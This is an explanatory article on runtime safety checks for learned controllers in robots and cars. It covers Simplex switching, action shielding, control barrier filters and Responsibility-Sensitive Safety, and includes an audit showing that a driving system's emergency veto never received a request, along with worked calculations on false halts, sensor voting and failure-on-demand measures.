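Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed in the 1980s, treats a machine as a source of events. A supervisor observes the events and can disable the controllable ones, such as a robot entering an aisle, but not the uncontrollable ones, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. In the original theory, the supervisor also can't make an event happen.

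Such a supervisor is enough when doing nothing is safe, as with a robot arm at rest, but a moving car also needs a braking command. Pure shielding only prevents events, while the other three designs can force one by sending the motors or brakes a command that the model didn't propose.

### Simplex: a second controller takes over

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module leaves the capable controller in charge as long as the simple one could still bring the machine back to safety. The states from which the simple controller can do this form its *region of attraction*.

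Suppose the warehouse robot's simple controller just brakes at 1.6 m/s², with no delays or margins. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.45 m to stop, so any state with at least that much clearance is inside the region. If the module decides every 0.05 s, the robot travels 0.06 m between decisions. With 0.52 m of clearance, another period at this speed would leave 0.46 m, so the planner can stay in control. With 0.50 m, it would leave only 0.44 m, so the simple controller has to take over now.

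For most machines the region is much harder to calculate. Engineers can prove only part of it, so the module switches earlier than it needs to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by giving a delivery robot several fallback controllers. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement.

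The team did most of the work before the robot moved. They divided the possible combinations of sideways and heading error into cells. For each cell, they calculated bounds on every path the robot could take under a given fallback controller. A cell counted as safe if all those paths stayed within 1 m and ended in a small central region where the controller provably settles. They split the cells that failed and tried again, and repeated the process for different path curvatures. Each controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

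They examined 24 controllers and kept two, one with a target speed of 1 m/s and the other 1.5 m/s. While the robot drives, the design works as follows:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where the command would take the robot.
3. It estimates the curvature of the path ahead and checks whether that predicted state lies in the region of any fallback controller, starting with the one that recovers fastest.
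4. If it finds one, the command goes through and the module remembers that fallback.
5. If it finds none, the remembered fallback takes over. It can still recover the robot because the module checked this before allowing the previous command.
6. During the recovery, the module may switch to a faster fallback once the robot is inside that controller's region.
7. The capable controller regains control when the robot is well inside the central region.

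The guarantee holds if the module predicts the robot's motion correctly and its estimate covers the curvatures the robot meets. The team tested it in simulation by reversing the capable controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the module let the robot drift 0.439 m on average before taking over from the capable controller, 3 to 5 cm farther than with either fallback alone (0.406 m and 0.392 m).

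It also brought a new risk. On the physical robot, at one setting for how far ahead the module predicts, the pair broke the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Neither fallback broke it when used alone, in a total of 86 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to direct switches to the faster controller during a recovery. Their proof covered an idealised robot, and its equations left out real effects such as wheel slip.

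After the team made the module predict slightly further ahead, they used it to guard a neural network trained on human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the fallbacks took over once per run on average, for 1.05 s at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. (These figures leave out takeovers at the start and end of the track.)

Blending the two controllers' commands can be unsafe even when each command is safe, though a designer might prefer it because a sudden switch can be rough. If one controller steers 10° left around a post and the other steers 10° right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Bansal and colleagues mention a gentler improvement, a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the simple controller sends limited information to the capable one to avoid unnecessary takeovers.

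### Shielding: unsafe options disappear before the choice

A shield tests each possible action in the current state and allows only those that meet the safety condition, as in the grid world with lava. Researchers also call this *action masking*.

Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, applies the idea to a simulated car. Twenty times a second, a conventional planner draws up to six options: stay on course, move slightly left or right, change lane to the left or right, or make an emergency stop. For each option except the stop, it tests whether the car's path comes too close to an obstacle. An option disappears if, at any point $s_k$ along the path,

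$$\lVert s_k - x_j \rVert < w_{\text{car}} + m(v) + w_j, \qquad m(v) = 0.40 + 0.05\,v$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of obstacle $j$, $w_{\text{car}}$ and $w_j$ are the half-widths of the car and the obstacle in metres, and $m(v)$ is a margin that grows with speed. At the car's cruising speed of 8.3 m/s, the margin is 0.82 m. The car's half-width is 0.93 m, so if a parked car's half-width is 0.90 m, the planner removes any path that passes within 2.65 m of the parked car's centre.

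A language-and-vision model then picks from the remaining options. It also receives the blocked options, each labelled with the obstacle that blocks it, so it can take the reason into account. The planner never removes the emergency stop. If it has removed every other option, the car stops regardless of the model's answer, so preventing actions then has the same effect as forcing one.

The guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the test. Pal's test treats moving obstacles as stationary, so a path can pass even though a cyclist is about to ride across it. It also represents each obstacle as a circle as wide as the obstacle, which leaves out the ends of long vehicles. A lorry 16 m long and 2.5 m wide becomes a circle of radius 1.25 m around its centre, although its ends are 8 m away.

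### Safety filters: the nearest safe command

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as necessary, as OntoCBF's did in the warehouse. The usual mathematics is the control barrier function. A designer writes a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. In words, the robot may use up its safety reserve, but the smaller the reserve gets, the more slowly it has to do so. At the boundary it may not use up any more.

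For a robot driving straight towards a pallet, the reserve is the clearance $d$ minus a margin and the braking distance:

$$h = d - d_{\text{margin}} - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The clearance shrinks at speed $v$. If $u$ is the commanded acceleration (negative for braking), the braking distance changes at the rate $vu/a$. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition becomes

$$-v - \frac{vu}{a} + \gamma h \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le -a + \frac{a\gamma h}{v}$$

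Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 m/s with 0.8 m of clearance and a margin of 0.2 m, and its brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² with no delay. It needs 0.45 m to stop, so the reserve is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.15 m. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the largest permitted acceleration $u$ is −1.6 + 0.2 = −1.4 m/s². A proposal to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² therefore becomes braking at 1.4 m/s², the closest value the condition allows. A proposal to brake at 1.5 m/s² passes unchanged. With 3 m of clearance, the limit would be about +1.5 m/s², and both proposals would pass.

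The designer's choice of $\gamma$ sets how early the filter acts. With $\gamma$ at 8 per second, the robot at 0.8 m could hold its speed, but it would have to brake harder later. When the reserve reaches zero, the condition requires full braking for any value of $\gamma$. A reserve that starts positive will therefore not go negative, provided the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² and the filter acts continuously.

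If a pallet falls into the aisle 0.5 m ahead, however, the reserve is already −0.15 m. With $\gamma$ at 1, the condition requires braking at 1.8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so no command is acceptable. The robot should still brake as hard as it can, which would stop it 5 cm from the pallet. But the designer has to program that response separately, because the filter's calculation has no solution. Conflicts between several rules can also leave no acceptable command, as OntoCBF's did when two robots approached a third from opposite sides.

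Finding the nearest command is easy here because there is only one number and one limit, but a machine with many joints has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Jäger and colleagues point out that the solver's running time is hard to guarantee for some kinds of motion. They also warn of chattering, in which small fluctuations near the boundary rapidly switch the filter on and off and wear out the motors.

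### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a minimum gap and a required response

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety takes the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, and compares the gap with a minimum. For a car following another in the same lane, Mobileye's researchers defined the minimum as

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

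Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the designer expects from it.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m. If the gap falls below this, the rear car has to respond within 0.5 s and brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. It then can't hit the front car as long as the assumptions hold.

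The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the designer assumes the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap drops to 12.8 m. A car that kept that gap and then braked at only 4 m/s² on a wet road could crash, even though its software had complied with the formula until then.

A fixed time threshold is simpler but works less well at higher speeds. Pal's car brakes fully when it is less than 1.5 s from a collision. If the obstacle is stationary, the car has $1.5v$ metres left but needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the car brakes too late above 12 m/s, even with no delay, and that is below its speed cap of 13.9 m/s. Pal plans to replace the threshold with a stopping distance based on the reasoning of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

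### Four conditions the designs share

These guarantees mean little unless every command passes through the check. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the check the last step before the motors, since an earlier check misses any command that takes another path. In Pal's system, the emergency braking rule runs after every other component, so it overrides the model, the planner's recovery routine and manual input. Certified control gets the same result by refusing any action without a valid certificate.

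The check also has to finish in time. Jäger and colleagues' decision module averaged 0.028 ms per decision over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, which had a control period of 50 ms. The slowest decision took 4.13 ms, well within the control period but almost 150 times the average. The slowest possible decision may take longer than any measured, and the team says this gap needs a formal analysis. A designer should decide in advance what happens if the check is late, and the safe choice is to treat a missing answer as a veto.

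The system has to be able to reach the fallback from the state in which the veto fires, and it has to return control to the learned model by a stated rule. Each design meets these conditions differently.

| Design | If none of the model's proposals is safe | When the model regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The last fallback that passed the check takes over | When the machine is well inside the central region |
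| Shielding | The designer must keep one option that is always available | It never loses control, but has fewer options |
| Safety filter | The filter computes a safe command, if one exists | As soon as its own command meets the condition |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car brakes at the prescribed rate | When the gap exceeds the minimum |

A Simplex module should return control to the model only when the machine is some margin inside the region. At the exact edge, the model could push the machine out again at once, and the two controllers would alternate. In Jäger and colleagues' design, the module therefore waits until a measure of the robot's error has fallen to a set fraction of its value at the edge of the central region. The choice of fraction made no systematic difference in their simulations, probably because the central region lay well within the larger one.

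Stopping isn't always the least harmful fallback either. Pal plans a "minimum risk maneuver" for cases where every option breaks a rule. It would rank the options first by the most important rule each one breaks, then by how hard the car would have to brake, which is $v^2/(2d)$ for an obstacle at distance $d$. At 10 m/s, a car must brake at 10 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 5 m ahead, which is more than most cars can manage, but at only 5 m/s² for one 10 m ahead.

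### A veto that never received a request

In November 2026, Pal published an audit of the Patronus system's behavior, based on its code and recorded drives. The car drove 36 episodes in CARLA, an open driving simulator, for a total of 39,207 control ticks of 0.05 s each, or 32.7 minutes. All the driving was in one simulated town at noon in clear weather. The model was Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. The planner used exact positions from the simulator for every vehicle and pedestrian within 60 m, including those hidden from view, and didn't use cameras.

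The system also had a veto for emergencies. The model could request an action outside the list of pre-checked options, but the veto blocked the request unless physical evidence supported it. Braking needed no evidence, but a swerve required an obstacle less than 3 m ahead or a pedestrian within 8 m. Emergency acceleration required a vehicle within 30 m behind, closing at more than 5 m/s.

The veto received no emergency request on any of the 39,207 ticks. Pal traced this to the parser, which converted the model's text into commands before the veto ran. The parser replaced a request for emergency braking with the emergency stop on the list, and a request to swerve with the first available move to that side. Only a request for emergency acceleration could still reach the veto, and the model never made one. Granting one would have had no effect, because another rule capped the car's speed at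 the planner's target.

The bypass removed the requirement for evidence of an emergency before a swerve. It didn't let an unchecked manoeuvre through, because the parser could only select options that had already passed the planner's test. In a system where the parser passed commands straight to the steering, the same mistake would have disabled the protection completely.

Other faults kept the model's reasoning from reaching the controls. The parser recognised only exact keywords, so when the model wrote that the car should nudge to the right, the parser missed the matching option and chose the default. The software also cut off the instructions to the model after 1,200 characters, and the list of options came last, so the model may not always have received it. The car followed the default, staying on course, on 90.8% of ticks. That was often right, and the model often recommended it, but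 the audit doesn't separate those ticks from the ones where the parser failed to recognise its recommendation.

The planner's own checks had errors too. One check compared widths incorrectly, which should have made every lane change look too wide for the road, but the log records the car executing one for five ticks. Another rule was meant to call for help after the planner had been stuck for 10 s, but it could never fire because the planner chose a new route and reset the timer after 8 s.

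When the car did get stuck, the model was supposed to write a short escape plan, such as moving 2 m to the left and creeping forward, for the planner to carry out slowly. This happened eight times. Three of the plans reached the controls, and in the other five cases the car went on waiting for one. Altogether it spent 22.9% of all ticks, about seven and a half minutes, waiting for an escape plan. Pal gives four causes:

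- The system sent its request for a plan only once, and lost it if the model didn't start working on that tick.
- The 1,200-character limit cut off the list of commands the model was supposed to use.
- The system could mistake an older answer about normal driving for the plan.
- Nothing ended the wait if no usable answer came.

Here the car could fall back to standing still, but the rule for returning control depended on an answer that might never arrive. Standing still is fairly harmless in simulated traffic but would be dangerous on a level crossing.

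The simpler protections did act. The planner removed unsafe options throughout, the rule against imminent collisions triggered emergency braking four times, and the rule protecting pedestrians did so once, for 213 ticks. Four episodes still included a collision, and the audit doesn't include the causes. Thirty-three minutes of driving, with no comparison run without the protections, isn't enough to determine how much safer they made the car.

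The veto was present and, as far as the audit shows, correctly programmed, but it was connected to a path that carried no requests. Someone who read only the architecture would wrongly conclude that physical evidence controlled every emergency request, and the zero vetoes in the log might be mistaken for good behaviour by the model. An engineer therefore needs to count how many commands reach a veto as well as how many it blocks.

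*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) places a Simplex layer around large models and proposes that every interface between a model and conventional software should report when it can't interpret an output. Such reports would have exposed the problem with Pal's parser, which silently replaced uninterpretable outputs with the default, so the log looked like normal driving.

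Pal's planned veto would check every action the car is about to carry out, regardless of how the model labeled it. Slowing down would pass automatically, small movements within the lane would have to be on the list of permitted actions, and riskier actions such as lane changes and escape plans would need physical evidence. The system would also limit the wait for an escape plan and reject any answer older than the request.

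### Answers that arrive too late

The audit also found that the car relied on old advice from the model. Alpamayo took between 8.4 and 24 s to produce an answer, with a median of 10.9 s, and the car reused the latest answer on every tick without checking its age. The simulation ran at about half speed, so the median delay was roughly 5 s of simulated driving, long enough for the car to cover more than 40 m at cruising speed.

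Pal proposes to give each answer an expiry time. If another road user is at distance $d$, closing in at speed $v$ and able to accelerate at up to $a$, the earliest it could reach the car is

$$t = \frac{-v + \sqrt{v^2 + 2ad}}{a}$$

The system would take the smallest such time among all road users and subtract the model's delay. If no time is left, it would discard the answer. For a car 30 m away that closes in at 5 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s², $t$ is 3.1 s, so an answer that took 5 s would arrive too late.

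Newer models are much faster. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports 160–190 ms from camera image to planned path for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model on a computer built for cars. In the same example, the model's answer would remain valid for about 2.9 s. Part of the speed difference comes from Pal's hardware, a single consumer graphics card that also ran the simulator. But 190 ms is almost four ticks of a controller that runs 20 times a second, so a veto shouldn't have to wait even for this faster model.

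### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo with a conventional driving system. Chief executive Jensen Huang presented the arrangement in a keynote on January 5, 2026 (transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*; date from Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026). He said that nobody can know an end-to-end system is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". The Mercedes-Benz CLA therefore runs Alpamayo alongside a second, fully traceable system, which took NVIDIA six or seven years to build.

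A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two. Huang said that Alpamayo drives when the evaluator is very confident that it can do so safely, and that otherwise the car goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". Like Simplex, this design has a capable controller, a simpler one and a module that switches between them. But the Simplex module tests whether the simple controller could still recover, while the test Huang described depends at least partly on confidence. If that confidence came from Alpamayo, the switch would have the same weakness as a confidence threshold.

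NVIDIA's written descriptions cover the two systems in more detail than the switch between them. When NVIDIA announced the CLA's software, it assigned "core driving" to the end-to-end system, and redundancy and guardrails to the conventional one. NVIDIA's product page describes the conventional system as safety-certified, with its own perception, which should help when Alpamayo overlooks something. An NVIDIA article on robotaxis lists deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that act as guardrails for AI. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo.

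These descriptions leave out what the evaluator measures, whether it is itself a learned component, how quickly it decides, and whether emergency braking can override Alpamayo while the evaluator still favours it. Emergency braking in ordinary cars can act while a person is driving, so it would be natural for it to override a model too. The CLA may therefore include a hard veto, but Huang's description of the switch isn't enough to establish one.

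The rule for returning control to Alpamayo is also missing. If the evaluator returned control as soon as its confidence recovered, a car in a borderline situation could alternate between two systems that choose different manoeuvres, such as passing a parked van and waiting behind it.

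## How are false halts traded against missed hazards?

Most of a veto's halts can be false even when its sensor is almost always right, because clear-path checks vastly outnumber hazards. Let $p$ be the share of checks with a real hazard, $d$ the share of those that the sensor detects, and $f$ its false-trigger rate on a clear path. The share of halts that are false is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}$$

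The warehouse robot's range sensor meets one hazard per 10,000 checks, detects 99% of hazards and triggers falsely once per 10,000 clear-path checks, so about half of its halts are false. With one false trigger per 1,000, it would still be right on 99.9% of clear-path checks, but 100 million checks would produce 9,900 correct halts and about 100,000 false ones, so about nine in ten halts would be false.

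A low false-trigger rate per check can still mean frequent stops. A robot that makes 20 checks a second makes 72,000 an hour. One false trigger per 10,000 checks means about seven an hour, and one per 1,000 means one every 50 seconds. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), a road-work detector used alone gave 12.3 false alarms an hour, or only one per 8,800 frames at about 30 frames a second. To average one false trigger per 1,000 hours, the robot would need a rate of one in 72 million checks.

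*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If the checks are independent and each has a false-trigger probability $f$, the risk over $n$ checks is $1-(1-f)^n$. At one false trigger per 10,000 checks, the risk reaches 11% after a minute and more than 99.9% after an hour.

In practice, checks aren't independent. One reflection may trigger ten checks in a row but cause a single halt, and at 20 checks a second, a pallet in view for five seconds appears in 100 checks, so it's better to count events than checks. If a robot meets one real hazard in ten hours and halts falsely seven times an hour, its operators see about 70 false halts for each real hazard.

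### Moving the threshold or the margin

A lower threshold for halting catches more hazards but causes more false halts. How many more depends on how well the signal separates hazards from safe situations. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the internal activity of a 3D object detector for signs of error. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch 50% of errors, 64% when set to catch 90%, and 76% when set to catch 95%. When set to catch 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate above 90%.

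Some signals are too weak for any threshold to help. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) examined 178 front collisions by simulated cars and considered limiting acceleration. The car sped up by more than 2 m/s in 35% of the three-second periods before a crash, but also in 25% of ordinary periods. Such a gain multiplies the odds of a crash by only 1.4, so a general limit would mostly have slowed the car down.

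The team instead built an emergency brake that looks for obstacles in the camera image. On recorded drives, the brake, with its first settings, triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 drives without incident, mainly because of parked cars. The detector draws a rectangle around each car, and when a car is seen at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners extend beyond the wheels into the planned path.

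The team narrowed the monitored strip from 1.6 m to 1.3 m on each side of the path, and used only the middle of each rectangle's lower edge. It also changed the brake to trigger when stopping in time requires a deceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, this moves the trigger point from 25 m away to 17 m, which gives up 8 m of warning. The team tuned these settings on the scenes it used for evaluation, so they may do worse elsewhere.

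Widening a safety margin has diminishing returns. Suppose the error in the warehouse robot's clearance estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. A margin of 0.10 m is too small 16% of the time, one of 0.20 m 2.3%, and one of 0.30 m 0.13%. If obstacles are equally likely at any distance, each extra 0.10 m adds the same number of false halts but prevents fewer collisions than the last.

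### Waiting for the signal to persist

A designer can also require several triggers in a row before halting. If errors are independent, a sensor that triggers falsely once in 1,000 checks will trigger falsely twice in a row about once in a million checks. At 20 checks a second, requiring two triggers reduces false halts from one every 50 seconds to about one every 14 hours.

Requiring several triggers in a row reduces false halts much less if errors persist from one check to the next. Suppose the sensor triggers falsely once in 10,000 checks, and each false trigger has a 50% chance of recurring on the next check because the same reflection is still there. Requiring three in a row then lowers the rate only to one in 40,000, compared with one in a trillion if the errors were independent.

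Waiting also increases stopping distance. The third reading arrives 0.10 s after the first, which adds 0.12 m for the warehouse robot and 3 m for a car at 30 m/s. The emergency brake in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* needs six camera detections at ten a second, so it can't act until half a second after the first. A missed detection restarts the count. If the detector finds an obstacle in 90% of frames, only 53% of attempts will reach six in a row.

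A veto can wait longer when the hazard is far away. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) works this out for a car that must keep the minimum gap of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the safest band of distances, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles without the car violating the gap. In the next band it can misjudge the risk for one cycle, and in the nearest band for none. A designer could therefore require three triggers in a row before the veto acts in the first band, two in the second and one in the third.

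*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a separate braking system with its own LiDAR. The system normally waits for several consecutive scans before braking, but brakes at once if an object is already close and blocks enough of the car's path. This exception matters most when something suddenly enters the path, because the system can measure the object's position before it can reliably estimate its speed.

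### How far ahead to look

Predicting further ahead gives a veto more time to act, but it also gives prediction errors more time to grow. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured both effects in a simple highway simulator. The car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on a limited budget. The researchers injected faults, such as skipping a checkpoint, into the commands from a rule-based planner.

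The monitor simulated each command several steps ahead and rejected it if any predicted state was unsafe or made the mission impossible. After a rejection, the car slowed down and followed its lane. In 108 runs with faults, the monitor raised the share of successful missions from 44% to 73%. The runs combined three random seeds, three checkpoint layouts, and faults that either persisted or partly cleared.

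The researchers then varied the horizon. They measured false rejections separately, in runs without faults.

| Steps ahead | Successful missions, with faults | Fallbacks per run, with faults | Feasible commands rejected, without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the monitor reacted too late. It intervened three times as often as with longer horizons, yet the car failed nearly half its missions. Tsai and Hariri considered four steps the best practical compromise.

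The false-rejection rates are weak evidence for a trend. They rise from 1% to 11% but drop to 2% at eight steps, where the car also completed every fault-free mission. The paper doesn't give the number of fault-free runs, but their averages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per horizon. If so, the comparison is based on one fallback at a horizon of one step, nine each at four and six steps, and two at eight. On these numbers, eight steps looks at least as good as four.

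The finding that very short horizons cause late reactions is more convincing, because the gap in success is large and has an obvious explanation. The number four won't transfer to other systems, since it depends on the simulator's time step, the faults and the fallback. Most of the injected faults threatened the mission more than anyone's safety. A small trial with a learned controller gave a similar improvement, from 28% to 75% in 36 runs per method.

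Changing the horizon couldn't have fixed most of the remaining failures. The fallback activated in all 30 failed missions examined, and only nine of them involved late or missing detection.

### Slowing before stopping

Slowing down usually disrupts work less than stopping, so a designer can allow it on weaker evidence. After a first trigger at long range, the warehouse robot could slow from 1.2 to 0.8 m/s, which cuts the clearance it needs to stop from 0.95 m to 0.60 m. It would stop only if later readings confirmed the obstacle or the clearance fell to 0.60 m. A false trigger lasting half a second would then reduce its progress by about 20 cm.

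The emergency brake in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* works in stages. It first prevents the car from accelerating when an obstacle is less than three seconds away. If braking becomes necessary, it brakes 20% harder than the situation requires, keeping deceleration between 3 and 8 m/s². The team also had to control how a halt ends, because the car's old plan assumed that it had kept moving, and returning to that plan would have made it accelerate hard towards the obstacle to catch up.

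Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how much the response matters. They saved simulated robot arms' states during household tasks and replayed them 128,340 times, either letting the robot continue or running a short recovery routine. They also calculated the cost of stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. An alarm system with this response is worth having only if its false-alarm rate stays below

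$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d\,s}{k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that would fail, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches, $s$ the cost saved by ending a failing attempt early, and $k$ the cost of interrupting a successful one. This applies the earlier cost-ratio rule to a whole monitor.

For one robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that checked for lack of progress caught 87.9% of the failures, but typically so late that stopping saved the equivalent of only 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start the task again. The monitor would therefore be useful overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the start would need a false-alarm rate below 2.0–3.3% across the two models tested.

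When the same alarms triggered the recovery routine instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the main tests. In a harder setting where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor saved money, consistent with the formula.

These failures were harmless because the robots only ran out of time. If each failure had caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm had always come soon enough to prevent it, a false-alarm rate of up to about 11% would have been acceptable, and the progress monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. The results are a reason to be wary of disruptive halts for minor failures, but they aren't evidence against vetoes that prevent injuries.

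### Letting sensors vote

A second or third sensor can lower one error rate without raising the other much. Suppose each sensor misses a hazard with probability $m = 0.01$ and triggers falsely with probability $f = 0.0001$, independently of the others.

If either of two sensors can halt the machine, the pair misses a hazard only when both sensors miss it, which has probability $m^2 = 0.0001$. Either sensor can cause a false halt, so the probability of a false halt is about $2f = 0.0002$. If both sensors must agree to halt the machine, the pair misses about $2m = 0.02$ of hazards and halts falsely with probability $f^2$, or one in 100 million.

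With three sensors and a majority vote, two have to make the same error. There are three such pairs, so the probabilities are

$$3m^2(1-m) + m^3 \approx 0.0003, \qquad 3f^2(1-f) + f^3 \approx 0.00000003$$

Two-of-three sensor voting causes fewer false halts and misses fewer hazards than a single sensor, which makes it attractive for machines where a needless stop is costly and a miss is dangerous.

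*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) uses the two-of-two arrangement. The system brakes only if the radar detects an object 3 to 25 m away on a near-term collision course and the camera image shows enough evidence of it at that spot. Checking that part of the image takes 0.12 ms on average. But if low sun blinds the camera, the car won't brake for an object the radar detects, so the arrangement is better suited to a car with a driver watching the road than to a driverless one.

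All these figures depend on independence. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Engineers often describe it with a factor $\beta$, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines as the probability that, when one channel fails, all the others fail in the same way. For two-of-three voting and a single-sensor error probability $q$, the result becomes approximately

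$$\beta q + 3\big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

The first term soon dominates because it shrinks only in proportion to $q$. The table compares independent errors with correlated errors at a $\beta$ of 10%, both at 20 checks a second.

| Sensors that must trigger | Misses, independent | Misses, 10% shared | Time between false triggers, independent | Time between false triggers, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
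| One of one | 1% | 1% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| One of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Two of two | 2% | 1.9% | 58 days | 83 minutes |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 19 days | 83 minutes |

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method for estimating $\beta$ in the digital safety systems of nuclear plants. Engineers grade eight aspects of the system, add up the points and divide by 51,000. The worst grades give a $\beta$ of 30% and the best give 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the two-of-three system would trigger falsely every four or five days instead of every 19.

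Those grades apply to equipment failures. When fog hides an obstacle from three identical LiDARs that are working correctly, $\beta$ may be close to 100%, and the three are hardly better than one. Adding a radar would help more than adding a fourth LiDAR.

### The measures industry uses

Process plants have long distinguished missed hazards from false halts. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) calls a failure *dangerous* if it stops the safety system from responding to a real hazard, and *safe* if it can trigger the system when there is no hazard. The *probability of failure on demand* measures dangerous failures, where a demand is a hazard that requires the system to act. The *spurious trip rate* measures how often the system activates needlessly.

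The probability of failure on demand adds up along the chain:

$$PFD = PFD_{\text{sensors}} + PFD_{\text{logic}} + PFD_{\text{final elements}}$$

The final elements are parts such as valves or brakes. If the sensors contribute 0.0012, the logic 0.0001 and the brakes 0.002, the total is 0.0033. Perfect sensors would still leave 0.0021, so it would be better to improve the brakes first.

Testing also matters, because a veto that rarely acts can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and a company tests the veto every $T$ hours, the veto is out of order for about $\lambda T/2$ of the time. At one fault per million hours, that fraction is 0.0044 with yearly tests and about 0.0004 with monthly tests.

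This measure is difficult to apply to learned systems. It is meant for rare demands (*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* assumes at most one a year), whereas a warehouse robot may meet several a day. IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour for frequent demands. The calculation is also based on how often components break, so it leaves out hazards that a working sensor misses, such as a thin cable that a LiDAR does not detect. The designer has to measure such misses separately and include them.

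### Putting a bound on the errors

Some monitors have a proven limit on one kind of error. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) limits false alarms over all the checks in a run instead of at each check. One way to do this is to keep a running score of the evidence that something is wrong. The score starts at 1 and is designed so that its expected value never rises while all is well. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, no matter how often the monitor checks.

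*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) adjusts this method for runs of a known maximum length. The adjusted version requires stronger evidence early in a run, which makes the monitor less sensitive to brief fluctuations but slower to report a fault present from the start. These guarantees cover only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy them.

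Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) bound missed hazards in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their controller steers using a neural network's estimate of the vehicle's position, but always keeps a backup plan that doesn't need the network, such as landing a drone in a field it can still reach. A monitor switches to that plan when an anomaly score suggests that the network's error has exceeded a set bound.

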